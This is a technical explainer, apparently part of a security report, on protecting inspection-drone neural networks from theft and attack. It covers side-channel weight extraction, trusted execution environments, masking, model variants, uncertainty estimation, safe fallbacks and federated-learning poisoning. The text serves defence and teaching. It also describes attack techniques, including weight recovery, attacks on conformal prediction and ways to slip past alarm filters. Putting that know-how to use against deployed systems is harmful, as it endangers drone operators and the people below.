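The Edge TPU result comes from *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for identifying the type, size and other settings of each layer. A 63-layer network would take about eight days. In one network with 308 settings, the only mistake was identifying a layer of 965 nodes as having 963. The researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess how branches of the network connect. Their university, NC State, announced that the technique had recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. That overstates the result, because the researchers recovered no weights, and a network can't recognise anything without its trained weights.

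The architecture is still useful to an attacker, because extracting weights usually requires knowing it. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) assumed this knowledge in *BarraCUDA*, where they extracted weights from the two Jetson computers. At six minutes per weight, extracting five million weights would take 57 years on one computer, or three weeks on a thousand. They considered a full extraction beyond their own resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which the owner of a crashed drone cannot do.

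Even the estimate of 57 years may be too low. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, point out that earlier studies extracted only a few weights, mostly from the first layers, and often from untrained networks. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements who tries to recover a whole trained network. Recovering even a simple network exactly could take more than 150,000 traces, while recovering a key for AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten.

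Rounding limits what an attacker can learn by measuring a chip's results. Between 8 and 16, a 16-bit floating-point number can only be a multiple of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, so measuring the result cannot reveal which number the chip added. A network also discards information as it works, so its deeper layers produce less varied numbers, which give the attacker less to compare.

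An approximate copy needs far fewer traces and can be good enough for designing adversarial examples. In the noise-free simulation, such a copy took 5,000 traces for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for VGG-11, but 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. *Kraken* (2026) notes that if the developer started from a public model and changed only a small set of weights, only those weights are secret, so an attacker can save work.

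These results suggest that a drone maker should first block access to the storage, the debugging connector and the shared memory, which can expose every weight at once. The hardware that decrypts the model also needs strong protection against side-channel attacks, because an attacker will target its key if the key is easier to extract than the weights.

### Starting only approved software

Protection begins with authenticated boot when the device switches on. A small program built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and the model. Android Verified Boot works this way and, according to *MATEE* (2026), keeps the data for these checks in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The device should also reject old releases, because an attacker could otherwise install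 a genuine version with a known flaw.

Authenticated boot makes it harder to install an altered operating system that reads the weights from memory. It does not hide the model, and an attacker may still find a flaw in the approved software after it starts.

### Releasing the key after a check

The next step is to store the model only in encrypted form and give the device the key after it has proved what software it is running. This proof is called remote attestation. A server sends the device a fresh random number. Protected code on the device computes a short digital fingerprint of the software, then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key held in the chip. If the signed fingerprint matches an approved version, the server releases the model or its key. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old response.

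*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) demonstrates encrypting and signing a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then sending it to a device to run inside the TEE. It also presents a version of the software adapted for the Jetson AGX Orin.

Attestation verifies a device's state only at the moment of the check. Oesch and colleagues warn that it does not prove a later inference used the approved model. It also provides little assurance if an attacker can tamper with the code that measures the software, or if that code measures the main processor but not the accelerator.

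A drone should pass the check before take-off, since it may have no connection in flight. Its designers then have to decide where to keep the key. If the key is only in volatile memory, a thief who finds a wreck with a dead battery gets only an encrypted file. But if the computer restarts in mid-air without a connection, the drone can't decrypt its obstacle detector. Storing the key permanently in protected hardware solves that problem, but a thief could then try to extract it. Keeping the key only in volatile memory is acceptable only if the drone can land safely without the model.

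### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep the weights hidden while the model runs. TrustZone, the TEE on many Arm processors, divides the system into a normal world for the operating system and its applications, and a secure world whose memory the normal world cannot read.

The secure world is usually small and slow, so most designs put only part of the model in the TEE. *TEE-X* (2026) runs a vision model's layers there on the main processor, because using the graphics processor could expose the weights. Its main calculation instructions each handle four multiplications at once, while the graphics processor of a Jetson Orin Nano has 1,024 cores.

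*DarkneTZ* (2020) divides a network by layers and protects the last ones in particular, because they are more likely to reveal private information about the training data. This reduces the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker finds out whether a person's data was used for training. However, the layers in the normal world remain readable, so the design is less suited to keeping the model itself secret.

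Choosing which layers to hide is hard because it depends on what the attacker already has. Suppose a company adapts a public network so that a drone can recognise power lines, and hides the last three layers. An attacker can copy the exposed layers from the drone, replace the hidden ones with the last three layers of the public network, and briefly retrain the result. Oesch and colleagues credit the work on TEESlice with showing that such public models undermine earlier ways of dividing a network into hidden and exposed layers.

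TEESlice separates the public and private parts before training. The public part can then run on the fast accelerator without exposing anything private, while the TEE holds the parts that contain the company's own work. But Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) found that this approach causes severe delays, because the parts depend on each other and can't run in parallel. If a network had 20 private parts and each exchange with the TEE took half a millisecond, the exchanges alone would use 10 of the inspection drone's 33 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues instead search for a small private network that can work independently of the public one, then train it.

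Onnx2TEE, which several members of Oesch's team helped develop, automates the division for models in ONNX, a common file format. It analyses how the model's operations connect and places the sensitive ones in the TEE, and is designed to keep delays short. Such a tool can find a faster division, but someone still has to decide what counts as sensitive.

### Using a fast chip without trusting it

Another approach keeps the TEE small and sends the heavy multiplication to an ordinary accelerator. Slalom does this while hiding the input from the accelerator. Suppose the weight is 3 and the private input is 5. The TEE adds a random number, say 20, and sends 25 to the accelerator, which returns 75. The TEE has already calculated 3 × 20 = 60, so it subtracts 60 to get 15. It can also check the accelerator's work without repeating the whole calculation.

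Slalom hides the input, 5, from the accelerator but must give it the weight, 3. Slalom therefore protects the user's data and the correctness of the result, but not the model.

Later schemes also disguise the weights, by reordering and rescaling them before they leave the TEE. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack, ArrowMatch, that undoes this by comparing the disguised weights with those of a public model. ArrowCloak, a stronger disguise from the same researchers, also adds a structured mask to the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) reports a way to break ArrowCloak by exploiting the structure of that mask. These schemes were designed for language models, but the repeated breaks are a reason for caution with any disguise that must take little computation to remove.

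An attacker can also break a TEE without reading its memory directly. In 2017, the CLKSCREW attack broke TrustZone by misusing the processor's power-management controls to cause errors. In 2020, Plundervolt used a similar method against SGX, Intel's TEE. Both attacks applied to particular processors and don't prove that current ones are vulnerable, but they show why a supplier should state which physical attacks it tested and which it left out.

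### Masking and hiding the emissions

A TEE does not stop a chip from emitting signals. Masking makes those signals less informative by splitting each secret number into random parts. For example, a device can store 13 as 200 and 69. Their sum is 269, but 8-bit arithmetic drops multiples of 256, leaving 13. The device chooses new parts each time, so measuring either part alone reveals nothing about 13.

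The whole calculation, including steps such as replacing negative results with zero, has to work on the separate parts. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network circuits whose area-delay product (chip area multiplied by processing time) was 4.7 to 5.4 times as high as without masking. A 20-millisecond inference would then take 94 to 108 milliseconds with the same chip area, or 47 to 54 milliseconds with twice the area. The inspection drone would need a circuit roughly three times as large to stay within its 33-millisecond limit.

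Hiding leaves the numbers unchanged but makes the signals harder to interpret. Shuffling is a low-overhead form of hiding in which the device performs the multiplications in a random order. If there are 64 multiplications, a particular one occurs at a given moment in only one of every 64 inferences on average, so the attacker needs many more traces. But the process that chooses the order also leaks information. Oesch and colleagues cite research that recovered the order from the traces. Once attackers know the order, they can sort the measurements and analyze them as if there were no shuffling.

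Neither method is easy to add to a finished accelerator, because masking needs special circuits and shuffling is designed for chips that multiply one pair at a time. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) developed a form of hiding for the Edge TPU that requires no change to the chip. They train several working versions of a layer's weights and pick one at random for each inference.

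An EfficientNet image classifier with three versions of its first two layers lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, but its inference time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, too slow for the inspection drone. For convolutional layers, which account for most of the computation in image networks, the chip has to compute every version and discard the unused results.

The protection was also uneven between layers. The researchers used a statistical test in which a score above 4.5 indicates a detectable leak. In a small network with two versions per layer, the second layer's score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only fell from 155 to 152. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer was below 4.5, but the first layer still reached 42. The eight-version test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. The score usually grows with the square root of the number of traces,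 so the first layer would probably have reached about 94 with 100,000. An attacker who records for ten days, as Horvath and colleagues did, can collect millions of traces.

### Building the protection into an FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the designer can define after manufacture by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. Designers can therefore add masking or tamper sensors that a standard accelerator lacks. Depending on the FPGA model, the chip may also accept only encrypted and signed bitstreams, store keys in protected memory, block attempts to read the configuration back, and erase its keys if the voltage or temperature is abnormal.

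These protections depend on the chip's own security. In 2020, the Starbleed attack broke the secrecy and authenticity of bitstreams on Xilinx 7-Series and Virtex-6 FPGAs, allowing an attacker to read the hidden design and load an altered one using only the chip's configuration interface. The weakness was in the silicon, so a software update could not remove it. Other FPGA families do not necessarily share it.

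Encrypting an FPGA's bitstream may not protect the weights, because many designs load them separately from external memory. A TEE on another chip could manage the keys and pass the weights to the FPGA, but the connection between the chips would then need encryption too.

### Rearranging the neurons

A network can also change its weights without changing its answers. Take a network with one input x and two neurons, where ReLU replaces negative results with zero:

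h₁ = ReLU(2x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), output = 3h₁ + 5h₂

If x is 4, the neurons give 9 and 3, and the output is 27 + 15 = 42. Now swap the neurons, multiply the old second one by 4 and halve the old first one. The next layer undoes this by dividing 5 by 4 and doubling 3:

h₁′ = ReLU(4x − 4), h₂′ = ReLU(x + 0.5), output = 1.25h₁′ + 6h₂′

The neurons now give 12 and 4.5, and the output is 15 + 27 = 42 again. The output is also unchanged for every other x.

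For a full layer with weights W and biases b, followed by a layer with weights V, the new values are

W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

where P reorders the neurons and D multiplies each by a positive number. A device could choose new values of P and D every time it starts, or even for every inference. Side-channel attackers usually combine many measurements of the same calculation, which is harder if the weights keep changing. The chipmaker NXP described this idea in a 2024 patent application.

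The method doesn't protect against adversarial examples, because an image that fools the original network also fools the rearranged one. It also doesn't stop an attacker from imitating the model through queries. A thief who copies the rearranged weights from memory has a working model without needing to restore the original order.

Even against side channels, rearranging and scaling the weights is weaker than masking. Scaling by a positive number never changes a weight's sign or whether a neuron outputs zero. If the device rearranges the weights only when it starts, the attacker can take many measurements before the next restart. Rearranging them for every inference takes more time and memory.

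The network's answers can also change on real hardware. Many small networks use ReLU6, which caps each neuron's result at 6. With that cap, the original neurons in the example would give 6 and 3, for an output of 33, while the rearranged ones would give 6 and 4.5, for 34.5. Rounding in quantized networks can cause smaller differences. Each rearrangement also changes the fingerprint of the weights, so an ordinary integrity check would raise an alarm. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds anything to masking and shuffling.

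### Giving each device a different model

If some weights will eventually leak, the manufacturer can try to make them less useful for attacking the rest of the fleet. Training each model from a different random start is not enough, because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose VeilNN, which gives each device its own variant of the model by adding neurons, splitting and merging layers, and slightly altering the weights. At moderate settings, it stopped an average of 49.19% of attacks prepared on another device. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes BMO, which treats each row of weights as a vector and randomly changes its direction but not its length. BMO stopped 68.68% of attacks, compared with 22.32% for the best existing method tested, and reduced accuracy on clean images by about one percentage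 point.

BMO's higher figure does not show that it is better, because the VeilNN tests counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, whereas the BMO tests counted only the wrong answer the attacker wanted. For a drone, mistaking a pylon for a tree is about as dangerous as mistaking it for sky. About half of the attacks still worked against VeilNN.

Both methods also depend on keeping the original model secret. With VeilNN, attackers succeeded 80.03% of the time if they had the original and 45.51% if they had only one device's variant. At its strongest setting, BMO stopped 89.33% of attacks made with another device's model but only 45.99% of those made with the original. A thief might approximate the original by capturing several drones and averaging their variants. If the variants differ only by independent random changes, averaging 100 of them would shrink those changes to about a tenth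 of their size. VeilNN alters the layers partly to prevent this.

The manufacturer also has to test every variant, since a random change could make one drone worse at recognising cables. A fleet of 1,000 could need 1,000 sets of tests after each update. Sharing a few variants among groups of drones would reduce the testing, but each theft would then expose a whole group. Different models don't help if every drone has the same password or operating system flaw.

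### Locks and watermarks

A hardware-locked model works properly only with a secret key held in the device, so a copied file is useless on another computer. HPNN is an early example. Researchers later recovered information about its key by studying the locked weights and the scores the model returned, without reading the key from the hardware. A lock also can't stop someone from querying the captured device to train an imitation of the model.

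Watermarks help the owner prove that a model was stolen. The developer can embed a hidden pattern in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret images. A watermark shared by all devices identifies only the manufacturer, so the developer needs to put a different mark in each drone to find out which one the model was stolen from. A thief may try to remove the mark by retraining or pruning the model, or to find it by comparing several copies.

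A watermark can support a lawsuit against a competitor who sells the model, but it doesn't stop someone from using a private copy to design an adversarial pattern for a pylon. Secret-image watermarks also work like a backdoor, so the developer has to make sure that nothing resembling those images can appear in front of a drone's camera.

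## Detecting unreliable predictions and falling back safely

An attacker who steals a copy of the drone's model will eventually find an image that causes a wrong prediction, and fog or an unfamiliar type of pylon can also cause one. The drone then has to detect that the prediction is unreliable and respond safely in the time that remains.

### Why a network's own confidence misleads

The last layer of a classifier gives each label a score z. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

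pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (sum of e^(zⱼ) over all labels)

If a network scores an image 4 for "cable", 1 for "branch" and 0 for "bird", it gives "cable" a probability of 94%. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 produce the same probability because only the differences between scores matter. An image with strong signs of a cable can therefore get the same probabilities as one with hardly any sign of anything. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so a network with only these three labels has to classify a toy kite as one of them.

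Training makes this worse because it rewards the network for pushing its confidence in the correct label towards 100%, and the training set has no images whose correct answer is "none of these". *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) notes that networks trained this way tend to be overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data). An attacker can also search for a change that makes the network assign high confidence to a wrong label, so a manipulated image may get a higher confidence than an ordinary one.

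Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a particular prediction can be trusted. It helps to distinguish two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when a drone's model trained on summer images first encounters an ice-covered insulator. More training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a cable only one pixel wide in a blurred frame. More training would help little, but flying slower or closer might.

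Monte Carlo dropout can help show whether a prediction is uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the network hasn't learned enough about such images. It runs the network several times with different neurons switched off at random. If every run gives "cable" and "branch" about 50% each, the image is probably ambiguous. If some runs give "cable" 98% and others give "branch" 98%, the network hasn't learned enough. A deep ensemble makes the same comparison across several separately trained networks. Running a 20-millisecond network ten times in sequence takes 200 milliseconds, more than the inspection drone's whole braking allowance of 167 milliseconds. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) calls methods that need several random passes impractical for time-constrained control.

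### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It works with any trained model. The developer sets aside labelled images that played no part in training, the calibration examples, and scores the model's error on each one. A common score is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. With n examples and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

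⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 examples and 5% allowed error, 1,001 × 0.95 is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score.

If that score is 0.80, the set in flight includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A clear frame with "cable" at 0.93 gives a set with one label. A hazy frame with "cable" at 0.45, "branch" at 0.40 and "sky" at 0.15 gives a set with two labels, and the drone can keep its distance because the set includes an obstacle.

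If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the first 951 is therefore 951/1,001, or just over 95%. This guarantee holds no matter how accurate the network is. It requires only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration example would not change the odds.

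The 95% is an average over all images, though. If 10% of frames are foggy, the sets could contain the correct label 99% of the time in clear air and only 59% of the time in fog, and the guarantee would still hold. A weak model can also reach 95% by listing almost every label. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) makes the same point about error bars in chemistry, which can be valid and still far too wide.

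An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing an image for the score it will get. Suppose a painted pattern makes the network give "sky" 0.97 and "pylon" 0.01. The score for "pylon" is 0.99, above the threshold of 0.80, so the prediction set contains only "sky", which indicates the highest possible certainty. The 95% coverage guarantee still holds for ordinary images, but it doesn't apply to images chosen by an attacker. A change of season can also break exchangeability, so calibration images from June are a poor basis for flights in January.

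Attackers can also try to increase a model's uncertainty. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* presents an attack that maximises it, making the prediction sets too large to be useful. Such an attack could halt a drone that is designed to stop whenever its model is uncertain. The paper also uses the attack in adversarial training. Adversarial training alone may not solve the problem, since some versions improve accuracy under attack but make the model worse at ranking its answers from most to least reliable. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the uncertainty of adversarially trained models as a notable research gap.

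Conformal prediction suits small devices because nearly all the work happens before deployment. During inference, it adds one comparison per label. Engineers have to calibrate the compressed model they will deploy, because rounding changes the scores.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning trains a network to report how much evidence it has for each label, as well as which label is most likely. For K labels, the network produces an evidence value eₖ of zero or more for each. The rest is arithmetic:

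αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = sum of all αₖ, probability = αₖ / S, uncertainty u = K / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of label probabilities is. The table shows three cases with the labels "cable", "branch" and "bird".

| Evidence | S | Probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.1 |
| 14, 13, 0 | 30 | 50%, 47%, 3% | 0.1 |
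| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |

In the second case the network has plenty of contradictory evidence, as with a blurred image. In the third it has no evidence, which is the correct result for a kite. Softmax has no equivalent of S, so its probabilities don't show how much evidence supports them. The calculation needs a single pass through the network, which *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes as particularly attractive for detecting hostile drones in real time.

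In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the method mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. They trace this to differences in the training loss and to whether training includes out-of-distribution examples.

Evidential deep learning is less resistant to attacks than it first appeared. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced the method, reported very high uncertainty for wrong answers under FGSM, a single-step attack. In a later test with PGD, which attacks in repeated steps, an evidential network accepted 52% of attacked images as reliable.

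### Three methods from York

That later test comes from the University of York, whose team develops GuardAI's uncertainty estimates. MC-CP (Monte Carlo Conformal Prediction) combines random passes through the network with conformal prediction, so its prediction sets reflect how much the passes disagree. Savva and colleagues report a test error of 3.99% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, compared with 4.57% for RAPS, another conformal method. This error is presumably the share of sets that miss the correct label, since ordinary classifiers make far more mistakes on these images. On a protein dataset where the task was to predict a number, MC-CP's intervals contained the true value 96.06% of the time, compared with 94.79% for a rival method.

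Larger sets and wider intervals would improve both figures automatically. Savva and colleagues describe the sets as compact but give no sizes, so the improvement is hard to judge. They also report no attacks on MC-CP, and its guarantee has the same weakness as that of any other conformal method. MC-CP needs more than one forward pass, so it suits decisions that can wait longer than one frame.

GUIDE needs only one pass of the original model, which it leaves unchanged. It traces which layers contributed most to the model's answers and connects a small evidential network to them. Barker and colleagues then train this small network on images that they gradually cover with black and white pixels, starting with the parts that matter most to the model. The target for each image becomes less certain as the noise grows:

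target uncertainty = s × (1 − c²/2)

Here s is the share of corrupted pixels and c is the original model's confidence in the correct label. If 60% of pixels are corrupted, the target is 0.36 when c is still 0.9 and 0.60 when c has fallen to 0.1. The small network therefore learns to output uncertainty in proportion to the damage, rather than copying the large network's confidence.

The test was whether GUIDE accepts familiar images and rejects unfamiliar or attacked ones. The attack was a version of PGD.

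| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar accepted | Attacked accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 87% | 7% | 5% |
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 90% | 7% | 9% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters and digits | 85% | 16% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 81% | 19% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 57% | 24% | 17% |
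| Flowers | Weeds | 75% | 20% | 10% |

Savva and colleagues summarise GUIDE more favourably, reporting that it accepted about 87% of familiar images, at most 8% of unfamiliar ones and at most 5% of attacked ones. They name the CIFAR-100, house-number and weed collections, but these figures match the easy test with digits and clothing. On the three named collections, GUIDE accepted 19–24% of unfamiliar images and 10–48% of attacked ones. It still clearly improved on the unmodified model in some cases. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the unmodified model accepted 66% of attacked images and only 64% of familiar ones.

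Barker and colleagues also tried FGSM and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. GUIDE did well against the salt-and-pepper noise, which is unsurprising because its training images contain the same kind of damage.

C-EDL (Conflict-aware Evidential Deep Learning), described by Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, starts from a network that is already evidential. It makes several copies of each input, altered in ways that should not change the correct label, and runs the network on every copy. It calculates a conflict score C between 0 and 1, which rises if the evidence for a label varies between copies or if two labels both have strong evidence within one copy. C-EDL averages the α values over the copies and multiplies them by e^(−δC), where δ sets how strongly conflict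 reduces them. With δ = 1 and C = 0.7, the factor is about 0.5. In the clear "cable" example, S would fall from 30 to 15 and u would double to 0.2, while "cable" would remain the most likely label at 93%.

With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, C-EDL cut the share of attacked images that were accepted from 20% to 1.25%. Results like this underlie the claim of a reduction of up to about 90%. The tests on handwritten digits also include a version that averages the copies without using the conflict score.

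| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary evidential network | Averaging only | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 52.2% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Japanese characters | 20.9% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Letters and digits | 7.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The figures are the shares of attacked images that were accepted, and almost all of the gain comes from averaging. This suggests that the attacks were fragile and that a small alteration often spoiled them. An attacker who knows about C-EDL could use expectation over transformation, which optimises one image against many altered copies at once. Barker and colleagues tested C-EDL with the same three standard attacks used for GUIDE, and none of them, as described, accounts for the altered copies. Until someone tries an adaptive attack, neither method's rejection rate is a safe estimate for a drone whose software a thief has copied.

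For C-EDL, the researchers chose the threshold using a separate batch of the same kind of unfamiliar images that they later tested, which helped the method. A drone maker can't calibrate this way for unexpected inputs because it can't collect examples of them in advance.

Barker and colleagues call C-EDL's extra computing time negligible. That may be true for their network, which has only two convolutional blocks and reads images up to 64 pixels wide. A drone's network that takes 20 milliseconds per pass would take 100 milliseconds to run five copies in sequence, three times the limit per frame. GUIDE should take less time because it adds only one small network to a single pass, but it needs access to the main network's inner layers, which some accelerators don't provide.

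In all these tests, the network also labels a whole image rather than locating objects within it. If an obstacle detector misses a pylon, it produces no bounding box, so there is nothing to score. GuardAI's multi-task consistency check has the same limitation. Barker and colleagues list object detection as future work for C-EDL. For now, an uncertainty score could help a drone decide whether a detected object is a cable or a branch, but finding a missed object requires a different check, such as a comparison with lidar.

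### What the device does after an alarm

Pikoulis and colleagues want GuardAI's perception systems to fail in predictable, controllable ways when they can't recover completely. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is an established way to do this. A complex controller runs the device most of the time. A monitor hands control to a much simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers can verify, before the device reaches a state from which it could no longer recover.

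For the inspection drone, the complex controller might be a neural network that steers around obstacles, and the simple one might do nothing but brake. The monitor would read the distance d to the nearest object ahead from a lidar and switch when

d ≤ v² / (2a) + v × t

where v is the speed, a is the braking rate and t is the time until the next check plus the time needed to hand over. At 15 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and t = 0.1 seconds, the drone must switch at 24 metres. At 2 m/s it can approach to within 0.6 metres, although its designers would want a margin for wind.

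This monitor doesn't need to detect whether the network is uncertain, faulty or under attack, so an image that fools both the network and its uncertainty estimate doesn't disable the monitor. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do. A thin cable may return too few laser points to be detected, and an attacker who hides a pylon from the lidar, as Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian, defeats the simple controller too. The monitor and the simple controller also need their own processor, or at least guaranteed time on a shared one, because an overloaded network could otherwise delay them.

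Such a monitor can use uncertainty estimates. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a review, describes a navigation method that uses conformal prediction to set the threshold in a robot's safety filter. The filter overrides commands that could lead the robot into situations the model wasn't trained on.

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes putting the backup on a second chip stacked on the main one. The second chip would monitor the main chip's activity and sensors, and switch to "shadow" AI models if it detected an attack, even without a network connection. The close connection between the chips makes detailed monitoring and fast switching easier. However, a shadow model is another learned model, so it lacks the main advantage of the simplex design, which is that the backup is simple enough to verify.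 The stacked chips could also overheat together, or the same electromagnetic pulse could disrupt both.

Slowing down is often the most useful first step because it gives the system more time to respond. At 5 m/s, the inspection drone needs only 2.5 metres to brake, so an obstacle detected at 25 metres leaves it 4.5 seconds before it must brake, instead of 0.17 seconds at 15 m/s. That may be enough time for several more camera frames, a slower check such as C-EDL, or even a remote operator to respond. But slowing from 15 to 5 m/s takes two seconds and 20 metres, so the drone has to start slowing before it gets close.

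Handing control to a person works only if the person has time to understand the situation. A car at 108 km/h covers 150 metres in five seconds, and a passenger who has been reading may need longer than that. A drone operator watching delayed video may never have enough time.

### Why no single action is always safe

Some devices can be dangerous if they simply stop when a prediction is unreliable. A drone near a power line falls on whatever is below if it switches off its motors. Hovering drains its battery, and if it uses false satellite positions to stay in place, it can drift into the line. Landing is better in an empty field than on a road. The drone therefore needs a ranked list of actions and the conditions for each: brake, move away from the line using motion sensors and lidar, then land at a place its operator approved before the flight.

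A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the collision it was trying to avoid. Moving to the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car must detect lane markings and other traffic to get there, perhaps with the same cameras that have just become unreliable. A car with a failed front camera might use radar and its remaining cameras to stay in its lane while slowing gradually. If it has lost nearly all its sensors, a controlled stop with hazard lights may be the least bad choice.

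A heart monitor that stops analysing whenever the signal is noisy could miss a dangerous rhythm, and patients who move or sweat often produce noisy signals. If it reports an emergency every time instead, nurses will start to ignore it. A reasonable fallback would keep recording, mark the model's result as unreliable, use a simple alarm for very high or low heart rates, and ask someone to check the electrodes. For a device that only advises a nurse, continuing with a warning can be safer than stopping.

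### Eighteen false alarms a minute

At 30 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of normal frames raises 18 false alarms a minute, or 360 in a 20-minute inspection flight, if errors in different frames are independent. If attacks occur on one flight in 1,000, nearly every alarm is false, and an operator who has to respond to each one will soon switch the monitor off.

The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. The table assumes that frames are independent. Its last two columns show the average number of frames needed to raise an alarm once something is really wrong, for monitors that flag 90% and 50% of bad frames.

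| Flags needed in a row | Average time between false alarms | Frames to alarm, 90% flagged | Frames to alarm, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.6 minutes | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 hours | 3.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 39 days | 5.2 | 30 |

Improving the monitor matters more than requiring more flags in a row. Each additional flag makes false alarms about 100 times rarer but adds at least 33 milliseconds of delay. With a good monitor, requiring three flags in a row fits within the inspection drone's allowance of five frames, though it leaves little time for processing. With a monitor that catches only half of the bad frames, the same rule takes almost half a second, which is too long for the drone to avoid the pylon.

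Real frames are not independent, which is also a problem for TERMon's alarms. If a strange shadow triggers the monitor for a full second, requiring three or four flags in a row does almost nothing to prevent the alarm. If such one-second scenes made up 1% of flying time, the drone would have about 36 alarms an hour with or without this filter. Engineers should count separate alarms per hour on recorded flights instead of multiplying error rates. An attacker can also evade the filter by making every third frame look normal, so that the monitor never flags three in a row.

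A running total is harder to evade. For each frame, the monitor adds the level of suspicion to the total and subtracts a fixed amount, and it raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. One extremely suspicious frame can trigger the alarm immediately, while mild suspicion has to continue over several frames. An occasional clean frame lowers the total but doesn't reset it.

The response can also start before the alarm is confirmed. A drone that brakes after the first flag and cancels three frames later loses only 0.5 m/s of speed, so it can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms. If the next frames confirm the problem, it is already stopping. A forced landing is much more disruptive and should require much stronger evidence. For a car in dense traffic, even brief unnecessary braking can be dangerous, so the same rule would need a different setting.

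### Monitors and fallbacks on real machines

Image collections can't show whether a complete system reacts in time and chooses the right action. Recent tests on real devices and vehicles show problems with both. The Intel stick tested by Kučerák and colleagues kept returning outputs during its silent failures, so a watchdog timer would have missed them. Sato and colleagues made an Autoware vehicle stop for a phantom wall. Stopping was the correct response to its lidar data, but on a motorway an attacker could use the same response to cause a crash.

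Waymo's June 2026 update, which slowed cars in suspected construction zones, did not prevent its cars from entering closed lanes that autumn. Slowing helps only if the software detects a possible construction zone early enough for the car to change course. Waymo then kept its cars off freeways, a fallback that did not depend on detection.

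## Learning, updating and watching a fleet over the network

When Waymo changed how its cars handle construction zones, it sent new software to the whole fleet over the network. A drone maker can use the same kind of connection to improve its model with data from the field, correct mistakes and look for signs of an attack. But an attacker who controls either the connection or a device that helps train the model may be able to harm every drone at once.

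### Training a model on many devices

Federated learning trains a shared model on many devices without collecting their raw data. A server sends the current model to each device, or client. Each client trains it briefly on its own images and returns an update, which is the change in each weight. The server averages the updates, usually giving more influence to clients with more data, and applies the average to the shared model. These steps repeat for many rounds.

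The main attraction of federated learning is privacy, since photographs of the homes below a power line never leave the drone. Savva and colleagues add that a single car does not collect enough data to learn to handle real traffic reliably. Bandwidth savings are less certain. A model with ten million 32-bit weights is 40 megabytes, so sending it in both directions for 50 rounds uses 4 gigabytes per drone. That is about as much as the video from five 20-minute flights, compressed to 5 megabits a second. Training requires so much computing power that a drone would probably do it on the ground while charging.

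### One bad client in ten

Suppose nine clients send an update of +1 for the same weight and a tenth sends −10. The mean is (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1, so one client has reversed the direction of the change. This is a poisoning attack, and someone who steals one drone and its valid credentials could attempt it.

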